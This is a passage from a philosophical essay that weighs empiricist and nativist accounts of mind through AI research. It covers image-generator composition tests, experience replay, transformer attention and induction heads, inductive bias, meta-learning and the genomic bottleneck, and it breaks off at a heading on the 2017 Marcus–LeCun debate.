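With two objects, the wrong descriptions included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A system that recognised the colours and shapes but not which colour went with which shape would have to guess among three descriptions and be right a third of the time. CLIP's score was close to that, and it rarely got both the colour and the shape wrong. The 0% is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. But the reserved pictures all showed a cylinder in front of a cube, so a consistent preference for the wrong descriptions was enough to make every answer wrong.

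CLIP was labelling pictures in these tasks, although Weiskopf describes them as image-generation tasks, so its failures need not carry over to every image generator. Lewis and colleagues mention another study in which Google's image generator Imagen sometimes did better than CLIP on a similar task. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failures to how CLIP matches text with images, not to how it represents either one.

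The evidence on DALL-E 2 is more direct. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested it on 75 simple prompts covering 15 relations, such as "in", "on" and "helping". The model generated 18 pictures for each prompt, and 169 people judged which ones matched, accepting only 22% on average. Familiar combinations did much better. People accepted 87% of the pictures for a child touching a bowl, but only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could also draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. It seems to have relied on what usually goes together, whereas Hume thought the imagination was free to rearrange ideas.

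Later models improved considerably. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL-E 3 on mostly the same prompts as DALL-E 2, and it did better on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%. But DALL-E 3 did worse when the researchers swapped the roles, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger", and on most prompts that combined two relations.

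By late 2025, the best models had nearly mastered the simplest tests. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people recheck an older test that includes giving two objects different colours and placing one beside or above another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image passed 96.7% of it when a language model first expanded the prompts. On a new test with 3 to 10 requirements per prompt, the best models met about 85% of the individual requirements, but no model got more than 35.8% of whole prompts right. If every requirement had an independent 85% chance of success, about 38% of prompts would come out entirely right, so the low score for whole prompts doesn't show an extra difficulty in putting many parts together. However, the models were weakest at counting and at two ways of combining objects, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing".

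Habit still affects newer models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, found that nine image generators tended to put whatever a prompt mentioned first on the left. This habit gives the correct layout when a prompt asks for the 9 and the 3 on a clock face, but the wrong one when it mentions the 3 first. Across many such cases, accuracy fell from 80–94% to 14–28% when word order conflicted with the correct layout. The models probably learned the habit from web captions, which show the same tendency. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) reports a related weakness. Models placed objects correctly 68.5% of the time when the prompt gave left and right from the viewer's position, but only 18.8% when it gave them from the position of something in the picture whose left was the viewer's right.

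Weiskopf concluded that such models lack the resources to combine ideas. That is now too strong, since current models can combine a few objects, colours and positions in ways that DALL-E 2 could not. A narrower objection still holds, because their success depends too much on whether the arrangement is familiar. A general faculty for combining ideas should handle a rabbit chasing a tiger as easily as the reverse.

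The hardest tests go beyond what most people could imagine. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 prompts to find the limits of the latest models, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met all the hard requirements in 23.9% of the tasks they could score. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 met them in 14.9%, or 33.0% when a language model rewrote the prompts first. Rewriting helped most when the prompt required a calculation, and did not help with spatial reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 40.5%, by writing a program to draw each picture. A program can assign every die a number and check the total before it draws anything. This result fits Buckner's proposal that a mind needs several cooperating faculties. Fodor's followers could also cite it, because the program combines its parts with explicit symbols, as they think the mind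 does.

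## Memory and attention as general-purpose modules

Buckner's domain-general modular architecture (DoGMA) rules out innate concepts and relies on several faculties that work together to derive knowledge of particular subjects from experience. Buckner names perception, memory, imagination, attention, reflection and sympathy. He advises engineers to model them with semi-independent neural network modules, each with its own pattern of connections or way of learning. He intends the acronym as a reminder that this is a hypothesis, which empiricists should keep only while the evidence supports it.

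The word "module" is usually associated with Fodor, who listed nine typical features of modules in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the most important is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor's modules are also domain-specific, with separate ones for faces and for sentences. Buckner requires neither encapsulation nor domain specificity. His modules perform distinctive operations and share more information internally than with each other, but they work on any subject and may overlap in the brain.

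Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, calls general-purpose faculties "horizontal" and those for a single subject, such as music, "vertical". According to him, psychologists grew dissatisfied with faculties in the nineteenth century because attributing perception to a faculty of perception only redescribes the ability. A working model avoids this complaint if it specifies the steps that produce the ability. On the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 142 Cameron Buckner*, 2022), Buckner described faculties as solutions to computational problems that brains and artificial networks share, and gave memory as one of the best examples.

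### Forgetting and experience replay

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, because the old and new skills depend on the same weights. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on A alone raises both weights to 0.5. Training on B alone then lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the output for A falls from 1 to 0.5. But the weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would solve both tasks, and the network approaches them if training alternates between A and B.

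Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. It is severe in video games, where one moment closely resembles the next. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, an agent that reaches a new level may forget how to play the previous one. It can also get stuck in one area of a game, where it collects only the experiences that keep it there.

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a remedy for forgetting called experience replay:

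1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.
2. The program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation as one record. It keeps only the most recent N records.
3. It draws a random batch of records from this store.
4. For each record, gradient descent moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

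DeepMind's researchers later trained the system on five games with and without replay. The table shows the best average scores.

| Game | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 |

Forgetting may not explain the whole difference, because replay also lets the network learn from the same record several times and breaks up long runs of nearly identical examples. The choice of records matters too. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replayed records more often when the network's estimate had been more wrong, and beat random replay in 41 of 49 games.

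Brains may use a similar remedy. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. *Learning offline* (2021) notes that engineers had proposed experience replay long before DQN, but that closer parallels with the brain emerged only once they combined it with deep networks. Replay is not specific to Atari games, so it is a good example of the general-purpose equipment an origin empiricist can accept as innate.

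### Ibn Sina on memory

Buckner connects these systems with Ibn Sina (died 1037), the Persian philosopher and physician whom Europeans called Avicenna. Kenny observes in *Ibn-Sīnā and Thomas Aquinas on the Inner Senses* that Ibn Sina worked out in detail a subject that Aristotle had mentioned only in passing. Ibn Sina distinguished five inner senses. The common sense combines input from the eyes, ears and other sense organs. A second faculty keeps the resulting images after the object has gone, and a third recombines them. The estimative faculty grasps what a thing means for the animal, as when a sheep perceives that a wolf is dangerous. Memory stores these meanings.

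Ibn Sina used this scheme to explain why a beaten dog fears sticks. Seeing a stick brings back both the image of the earlier stick and the harm that came with it. A DQN record likewise combines an image with a reward. But the dog remembers the beating when it sees a stick, whereas DQN draws old records at random and uses them only for training. The Episodic Controller, a 2016 DeepMind system that features prominently in Buckner's chapter on memory, is a closer match. It records the highest total reward that has followed each action in each situation. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar earlier ones and takes the action that worked best in them.

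Ibn Sina's theory of knowledge fits empiricism less well. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Avicenna vi* describes perception, imagination and finally conception as stages that free a form from more and more of its particular circumstances, until a concept applies to every member of a species. This resembles Locke's account of abstraction. However, Ibn Sina also thought that to grasp universal concepts, the human intellect needs help from the Active Intellect, an immaterial being outside the mind. Scholars disagree about whether this being supplies the concepts or only enables people to abstract them. On the first reading, the inner senses prepare the mind for general ideas but don't produce them.

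### Memory in language-model agents

Many current agents run on language models whose weights stay fixed while they work, so new experience can't overwrite old skills, but the model also can't learn anything lasting. The agent can use whatever text is in its input, and its designers usually add a store outside the network for other information. Coding agents, for example, often write notes to files and read them in later sessions.

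In an influential 2023 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues created 25 simulated characters living in a small town, each run by a language model and given a written record of what it had observed. A program scored every entry for how recent, important and relevant it was, then put the highest-scoring entries into the model's input. The characters also drew general conclusions from their records, such as what a neighbour cared about, and stored those too. People found the characters less believable when the researchers disabled parts of this memory.

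These designs support Buckner's claim that memory is a separate problem that a bigger network doesn't automatically solve. Their use of a text file fits DoGMA less well, because Buckner wants every module to be a neural network.

### From William James to the transformer

Buckner pairs attention with the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James wrote that attention "implies withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". He complained that Locke and Hume had hardly mentioned it, because they treated experience as simply given. James thought that countless things reach a person's senses without becoming part of their experience, because they don't interest that person. If he is right, empiricists need a theory of attention from the start, because what people learn from experience depends on what they select.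 But in the book's last chapter, James argues against empiricists that experience cannot explain all of the mind's structure, and traces some of it to accidental variations in the brain.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects information by calculation. It represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Multiplying this list by three sets of learned weights gives a query, a key and a value. The query and keys determine which tokens are relevant to each other, and the values carry the information that passes between them:

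attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ gives a score for every query with every key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming extreme when d is large. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

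Suppose that in the sentence "The dog crossed the road because it was hungry", the token "it" draws only on "dog" and "road". Let d be 4, the query of "it" (2, 0, 0, 2), the key of "dog" (1, 0, 0, 1) and the key of "road" (0, 1, 1, 0). The query's score is 4 with "dog" and 0 with "road". Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the value of "dog" is (10, 0) and that of "road" is (0, 10), the result is (8.8, 1.2), which comes mostly from "dog". A unit that performs this operation with its own learned weights is called an attention head, and each layer of a transformer has several.

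### Induction heads

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2022 that some attention heads, which they called induction heads, learn to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Ibn Sina" and later "Ibn" again, and each word is one token. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded at "Sina" that the previous token was "Ibn". At the second "Ibn", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head gives "Sina" a high weight and makes it more likely as the next token. In general, after A, B and a second A, the head predicts B. It can do this even in a random sequence that the model has never seen.

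In the experiments, transformers with at least two layers developed induction heads during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Induction heads also bear on Fodor's objection about the bell and the food. In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, Weiskopf adds that even if the thought of a bell came with a label recording its past associations, the label would need an explanation. In this case, the label comes from the earlier head, which labels each token with the one before it. The induction head then uses that label to find what followed.

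Some attention heads copy meanings rather than exact words. Olsson and colleagues found that certain induction heads in larger models also matched corresponding words in different languages. In a note to his book, Buckner quotes their remark that such behaviour is "spiritually similar" to copying, and suggests that copying and abstraction may be mathematically close. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2025) later distinguished heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words and help with translation. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

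Induction heads are weak support for Hume's Copy Principle, which concerns the origin of simple ideas in sensation, because an induction head moves information about a token that the model can already represent. It is more like Hume's custom, which leads someone who has seen one thing follow another to expect the same again, though custom normally takes many repetitions and an induction head needs only one. The looser idea that thought starts from copying has better evidence. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2025 that many heads that represent a whole task, such as giving the opposite of a word, had been induction heads earlier in training. Their finding is about language models, and children may develop differently.

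### Is transformer attention really attention?

Softmax weights in a transformer add up to 1, so a token that gains weight takes it from the others, much as attention, in James's account, withdraws from some things to deal with others. But James was describing a person who can follow only a few things at once, whereas a transformer runs many heads in parallel, and these do not compete for a limited supply of attention. James also considered the focusing of consciousness essential to attention and discussed at length the effort of keeping one's mind on a dull subject, and nothing in the transformer's attention formula corresponds to either.

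The same operation could just as well be called memory. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the attention formula is equivalent to the retrieval step in a type of Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory. In 2024, Li Ji-An and colleagues found that induction heads behave much like a psychological model of how people recall lists of words. The name "attention" is therefore poor evidence that transformers have the faculty James described. That claim has to rest on what the mechanism does, and it selects relevant information, which is only part of what James meant by attention.

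Buckner can accept much of this. He allows that attention may turn out to be a mode of the other faculties, and he told the Brain Inspired podcast that how to count the faculties is a dispute among fellow empiricists.

Transformers pose a harder problem, because they repeat nearly the same layer many times yet work on text, images and sound. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, to play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. If one uniform network can do all this, an empiricist may not need a separate module for each faculty. Training can still produce specialised parts, such as induction heads, but these are learned rather than built in. This would favour an empiricism closer to the extreme reading of Sutton than to DoGMA. Current agents are evidence for separate modules, since their designers still find it useful to add an external memory to a uniform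 network.

### Rushing and Herrmann's review

This question is hard to settle partly because DoGMA does not specify how many modules a mind needs or how they interact. Rushing and Herrmann, who complain that it lacks a formal statement, suggest that Buckner could have used an existing framework, such as a formula by Marcus:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for algorithms, r for formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. According to Marcus, empiricists set r and k to zero and minimize a. DoGMA also excludes innate concepts from k, but it allows several powerful algorithms. The most distinctive part of Buckner's proposal is how faculties work together, and the formula has no term for this, so Rushing and Herrmann think he probably needed a new framework.

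The complaint is fair when applied to DoGMA as a whole, though researchers can test individual modules, as they did by removing replay. A test of the whole might compare a modular system with a uniform one, using the same data and amount of computation. Buckner would have to name in advance the tasks on which the modular system should do better. Otherwise he could respond to a failure by revising the list of faculties.

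Rushing and Herrmann also doubt that the history of philosophy has much to teach engineers. Their example is Ibn Sina. Buckner admits that Ibn Sina was wrong about the brain but recommends his general picture of a hierarchy that turns sensory information into increasingly abstract formats. Rushing and Herrmann reply that engineers already know such hierarchies are useful and have learned about memory from cognitive science, which offers more detailed and plausible models. They find more novelty in Buckner's suggestions about moral sentiments, but think these also need more detail.

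Buckner does not seem to have published a reply. In the 2022 podcast, he had made a modest claim for the value of the history, comparing an engineer who reads Hume to a landscape painter who visits the Scottish Highlands, where the view may suggest what to paint but not how to paint it. His most promising example was the problem of control, which arises when modules conflict. A system with both memory and imagination must not mistake an invented event for a remembered one. Hume thought that people tell them apart by vividness, since memories are usually more vivid than imagined events. Buckner concedes that this is not an algorithm, and vividness is unreliable even for people, who sometimes vividly remember things that never happened.

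## The built-in assumptions that learning requires

A learner has to judge cases it has never met, and its training data alone cannot determine those judgments. It also needs an inductive bias, which is anything other than the training data that makes it prefer one generalisation to another. Origin empiricists therefore have to accept some built-in bias along with their general-purpose faculties. How much they concede depends on what kind of bias learning needs and whether experience can supply it.

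### Why no learner can be unbiased

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic argument that learning requires built-in assumptions. A learner without them would consider every possible way of sorting things into members and non-members of a category, and prefer none. It would reject the ones that contradict its examples. When it met something new, exactly half of the remaining ways would make the new thing a member, because each of these has a counterpart that sorts everything else the same way but makes the new thing a non-member. The learner could therefore only repeat the labels it had already seen.

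Suppose three digits record whether an object is red, square and large, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are eight kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A teacher labels six kinds, saying that 100, 101 and 110 belong to a category and that 000, 001 and 010 do not. Only four of the 256 labellings fit these examples. They fit equally well and differ only on the two remaining kinds, 011 and 111. The obvious guess is that the category consists of red things.

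| Is 011 a member? | Is 111 a member? | Correct answers from the guess "red things" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |

On average, the guess gets one of the two objects right. The opposite guess scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, which also averages one, and every other guess has the same average.

"No free lunch" theorems generalise this result. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right, on average, across all possible yes-or-no problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). The difficulty resembles Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify the belief that past patterns will continue.

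The argument does not favour nativism over empiricism. A learner needs a bias, but the bias need not be a concept of red or a special system for colours. The theorem also applies to minds with many innate concepts, which would do no better than others if every labelling were equally likely.

### Simple data and soft preferences

Goldblum and colleagues reply that labellings are not all equally likely in the real world. They measure the complexity of a string of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can produce "01" repeated 500 times, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most about one binary string in a million has a program at least 21 digits shorter than the string. Real data are far more orderly than a typical string. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress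 the labels in real datasets, the results were much smaller than random labels would allow.

Neural networks share this preference for order even before training. Language models with random weights produced simple repeating sequences exponentially more often than complicated ones. A preference for simplicity is about as general as a bias can be, so it suits an empiricist. But if simplicity is measured by program length, it depends on the programming language, so something still has to determine what counts as simple for a given learner. Switching languages changes the length by a limited amount, which hardly matters for a huge dataset but may matter for the few examples a child gets.

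A bias also doesn't have to exclude anything. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts restrictions, which make some solutions impossible, with "soft" biases, which only make them less preferred. His main example fits a curve to points with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and penalises the higher powers more:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

Here γ is greater than 1, so the penalty grows with the power j. Suppose γ is 2 and the points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three and has a penalty of 2. The curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x also passes through all three, but its penalty is 62. The learner therefore selects the line, but if enough additional points lay on the curve, the curve's better fit would outweigh its larger penalty.

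Deep networks can represent many solutions but seem to favour some over others. They can memorise photographs with random labels, so their architecture doesn't prevent them from learning arbitrary pairings, yet they still generalise well from real labels. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which defends language models as evidence about language, concludes that soft preferences shape a large network's learning more than hard limits on what it can represent. This weakens the case for an innate device that considers only rules a human language could have, since a learner that considers every rule may also succeed if it tries the right ones first.

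### Where the bias comes from

Engineers rarely write down a bias as an explicit rule. It results from several decisions at once:

| Source | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolution applies the same filters everywhere in an image |
| Initial weights | A good starting point puts some solutions within a few steps |
| Loss | A penalty on large weights favours some of the functions that fit |
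| Optimizer | Step size and stopping time affect which solution training reaches |
| Choice of data | Adding mirror images makes left and right matter less |
| Earlier training | A network that has learned to detect edges can reuse them |

The optimizer may matter less than researchers once thought. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised well without gradient descent, and they attribute this mostly to architecture.

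*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes the bias of machine learning models as a product of human experience, scientific knowledge and repeated research. Even a network that starts with random weights can therefore benefit from decades of work by people who knew what images are like. Its success shows what a learner with that bias can acquire from data, but doesn't explain how a child would acquire the bias.

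### How weight sharing builds in a symmetry

Convolution builds in a property called equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a change T if it makes no difference whether the change comes before or after the function:

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

A function f is invariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) equals f(x). In the earlier row of six pixels, moving the bar two places to the left also moved the detector's response two places to the left, so the detector was equivariant to shifts, except at the edges. Taking the maximum of the responses then produced an invariant result.

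Weight sharing guarantees this, and for a layer of simple detectors nothing else would. Suppose the detector at each position i had its own weights wᵢ:

z(i) = Σₘ wᵢ(m) × x(i + m)

If the picture moves one place to the right, the detector at i receives what the detector at i − 1 received before. Equivariance requires it to give the same response that its neighbour gave. This can hold for every picture only if the two detectors have the same weights, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of neighbours. A network with shared weights can therefore be trained on bars only on the left and still detect them on the right, whereas a network with separate weights would have to learn to detect them at each position separately.

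Other architectures build in other symmetries. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), by Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, attributes equivariance over permutations to attention, meaning that if the tokens change order, the outputs change order in the same way. A transformer that gets no other information about position treats its input as an unordered collection, which is a much weaker assumption than the one built into convolution.

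Brains have no known way to copy the strength of a connection from one patch of visual cortex to another. If they have the same symmetry, they probably get it in another way, such as through growth or learning, so it matters whether a network can learn that symmetry.

### Vision transformers and convolution

The vision transformer provides a test. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. The network still had some bias towards images, since each patch kept neighbouring pixels together and the same weights processed every patch. But the network added a list of adjustable numbers to each patch for its position, and these lists initially held no information about rows, columns or distance, so it started without knowledge of how the patches fitted together.

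After training, patches close together had similar lists, and so did patches in the same row or column. The network had learned the two-dimensional layout of pictures from labelled examples.

Transformers needed a great many pictures to match convolutional networks. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, they were usually a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. In a separate comparison on samples from a larger collection, a transformer did much worse than a similar convolutional network when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. After training on the full 300 million, the best transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet. The best convolutional network trained on the same pictures reached 87.54% and used about four times as much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded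 that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Later work narrowed that conclusion. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled pictures. The best one reached 90.4% accuracy, matching transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Data can therefore replace convolution, but there is little evidence that convolution becomes a handicap when data are plentiful.

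Convolution still helps when data is scarce. *X-Distill* (2026), a paper on training robots, credits it with a crucial advantage there. *IBiT* (2025) made vision transformers more accurate on small datasets by adding a bias like convolution's.

These results support the empiricist claim that a system can learn a bias that others build in. Wilson cites evidence that trained vision transformers can be more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, whose symmetry is imperfect in practice because they sample the image coarsely. But no child sees hundreds of millions of labelled photographs, so although experience could supply the bias in principle, evolution might still supply it in people because learning it would take too long.

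### Putting a bias into the starting weights

Architecture is one way to give a network a head start, and meta-learning, or learning to learn, is another. In meta-learning, a program searches for initial weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. It briefly trains a copy of the network on one task by gradient descent, which changes the copy's weights from θ to θ′. It then tests θ′ on new examples from the same task and adjusts θ so that the next copy will do better. It repeats this over many tasks.

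A bias that helps a network learn familiar tasks can hinder it on a different one. Suppose a network has one weight, each task has its own target for that weight, and training moves the weight halfway to the target. If the targets are 4 and 6, the best starting point is 5, from which the weight reaches 4.5 or 5.5. From 0 it would reach only 2 or 3. But if a new task has a target of −6, the bias toward 5 leaves the weight at −0.5, farther from the target than the −3 it would reach from 0.

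Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, compared the two sources of bias by meta-training 430 models. In one task, a network was given five examples each of 20 handwritten characters and had to recognise new examples. Guessing would give 5% accuracy. The table shows the results on alphabets not used in meta-training.

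| Architecture | Random start | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Recurrent | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Good starting weights nearly eliminated the gap between the transformer and the convolutional network. The gap returned after meta-training on ancient alphabets, which prepared the networks less well for the test. Architecture mattered most when the earlier tasks had not covered what the network needed.

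Every architecture failed badly when the new tasks were very different. The researchers also meta-trained networks to compute remainders after division by numbers from 1 to 20, then tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. With 20 examples, one meta-trained recurrent network had an average squared error of 89, compared with 57 for the same type of network after one step from a random start. The meta-trained network kept fitting the patterns it had learned from the earlier tasks.

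R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. A prior assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. They defined a prior over artificial languages, drew many languages from it, and meta-trained a network to learn each one from a few examples. The network acquired some of the prior's preferences without storing any of its rules. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues cite this as evidence that fast learning doesn't require symbols in the mind. Bencomo and colleagues describe related work from 2020 in which meta-learning cut the number of examples a network needed to learn new linguistic rules from about 20,000 to 100.

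This success doesn't clearly help the empiricist. The network had no explicit grammar, but its starting weights reflected the prior that the researchers wrote. Weights set in advance are innate representations in the sense of *Rethinking Innateness*. Meta-learning shows how much such weights could do if brains had them.

Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, combined the weights of networks that had each learned to repeat a pair of numbers, such as "1 5 1 5". They took the weights of a network that had learned the pair 1, 5, added those of a network for 2, 6, and subtracted those of a network for 2, 5. The resulting network produced 1, 6, although it had never been trained on that pair. This worked much more reliably when the networks started from meta-learned weights than when they started from random weights or weights from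 ordinary training. The meta-learned starting weights apparently prepared the network to treat the first and second numbers as separate parts, much as a symbolic rule with two variables would.

### Evolution and the genomic bottleneck

Evolution is the obvious counterpart of meta-learning in nature. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025), each generation of simulated networks learned a task, and the networks that learned best had the most offspring. Each offspring started with the weights its parent had before learning, with small random changes, so it inherited nothing the parent had learned, just as children do not inherit their parents' vocabulary.

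In one task, the networks learned which attributes belong to various plants and animals. Without evolution, they needed 1,597 rounds of training on average. After 4,000 generations of evolution they needed 148, although they still could not do the task before training. Unevolved networks learned to separate plants from animals before birds from fish, whereas the evolved ones learned the distinctions at every level together.

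The experiment shows that selection can produce a readiness to learn without producing finished knowledge. But Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved and tested these networks on the same small task, so the result doesn't show whether the readiness was general. A nativist could describe that readiness as a system for learning about one subject.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that a genome is too small to specify a brain connection by connection, a limit he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has an estimated 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, specifying them all would take over 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes must therefore encode compact rules for growing the wiring. Buckner thinks Zador's evidence makes innate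 knowledge of particular subjects unlikely and supports innate general wiring patterns that guide how neurons organise themselves.

The bottleneck does favour repetition. "Use the same filter everywhere" is a short instruction, and Goldblum and colleagues note that 280 characters of code are enough to describe a vision network that performs close to the best. But a rule about a single subject, such as "flick the tongue at small, dark, moving things", can also be short. Zador stressed how much animals can do with little or no learning. Spiders, for example, are ready to hunt when they hatch. His argument rules out a genome that lists the strengths of all the connections in an adult brain, but the genome could easily encode a few dozen innate concepts or special learning systems.

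### Is convolution domain-general?

Buckner applies his range-of-inputs test to convolution. He argues that its bias towards translation invariance, which Marcus has called innate knowledge, is compatible with origin empiricism if it applies by default to non-spatial subjects too. The bias is a much weaker assumption about space than Euclid's geometry, which Descartes and Leibniz thought innate, and it also applies to other data with the right mathematical pattern. Buckner considers it irrelevant whether evolution originally favoured the bias because it helped animals to see.

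An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues seems to support him. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images with one pixel for each column. Convolutional networks learned to classify these images well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. However, the researchers attribute this to the networks' tendency to find simple solutions, and say that the networks had to overcome the assumptions of convolution. Their success therefore doesn't show that convolution is equally suited to every kind of data.

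To test how general a bias is, we can train a network that has it and a similar network that lacks it on the same limited data from many subjects, and see where the bias speeds up learning. Checking only that a network accepts many kinds of input is too weak a test. Convolution should help with photographs, sound and Go boards, where nearby elements belong together and the same pattern can occur in different places, but not with airline tables or with photographs whose pixels have all been shuffled in the same random way. So convolution is less general than a preference for simplicity. But its limits depend on how the data are arranged, not on what they are about. It suits photographs of faces and galaxies equally well, whereas innate systems for faces, kinship or tools are limited to particular subjects.

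If "general" only means "not about a particular subject", this reply also makes some nativist proposals general. Spelke's concept of an object, for example, applies to nearly everything an infant can see or touch. Buckner can still exclude it because it is a concept rather than a way of processing input. But his argument then depends mostly on that distinction, and starting weights tuned for a domain are not clearly either one.

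### When earlier learning counts as innate

Whether a bias is innate depends on whether learning includes the experience of ancestors or only that of the individual. Weights that evolution supplies are innate in the animal that inherits them. In the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer tried to reconcile empiricism and nativism by treating inborn ideas as the inherited experience of ancestors, a view that William James attacked. An empiricist cannot use natural selection in the same way, because it favours some variations over others without passing on what any animal learned. Locke's theory was in any case about the experience of individuals.

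Pretraining is different because the network learns from data before it is given the new task. When a language model picks up a pattern from three examples, its ability to do so comes mostly from earlier text. Griffiths and colleagues write that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks that start from scratch. In a comparison with people, pretraining might stand for childhood or for evolution. If it stands for childhood, the model shows how experience could produce a quick learner, provided that a child gets enough of the right experience. If it stands for evolution, the model illustrates a rich innate endowment, so researchers who don't specify which they mean can cite the same result for empiricism or nativism.

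A moderate empiricist can accept innate learning rates, local connections, repeated wiring, a timetable for development and a preference for simple solutions. Evolved starting weights are also acceptable if they speed up learning across many unrelated subjects. If they help only with learning language or understanding other people's intentions, the empiricist has conceded an innate learning system for one subject, even if the weights contain nothing that looks like a concept. So far, meta-learning has produced its clearest gains on tasks similar to those it trained on. If evolution works similarly, its biases would tend to suit the problems that ancestors met repeatedly. Those problems may have been broad, such as learning from a changing environment, or narrow, such as recognising a mother's face.

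## The nativist case for innate knowledge in AI

Every learner needs some bias, though it can be as slight as a preference for simple solutions. Many nativists think AI needs much more, including built-in knowledge of objects, people and causes. Marcus defended this view at New York University on 5 October 2017 in a debate with Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had been among the first to train convolutional networks by gradient descent. *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the debate announcement from the university's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, contrasted LeCun's general mechanisms for learning from the environment with Marcus's "innate domain-specific machinery".

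### The 2017 debate

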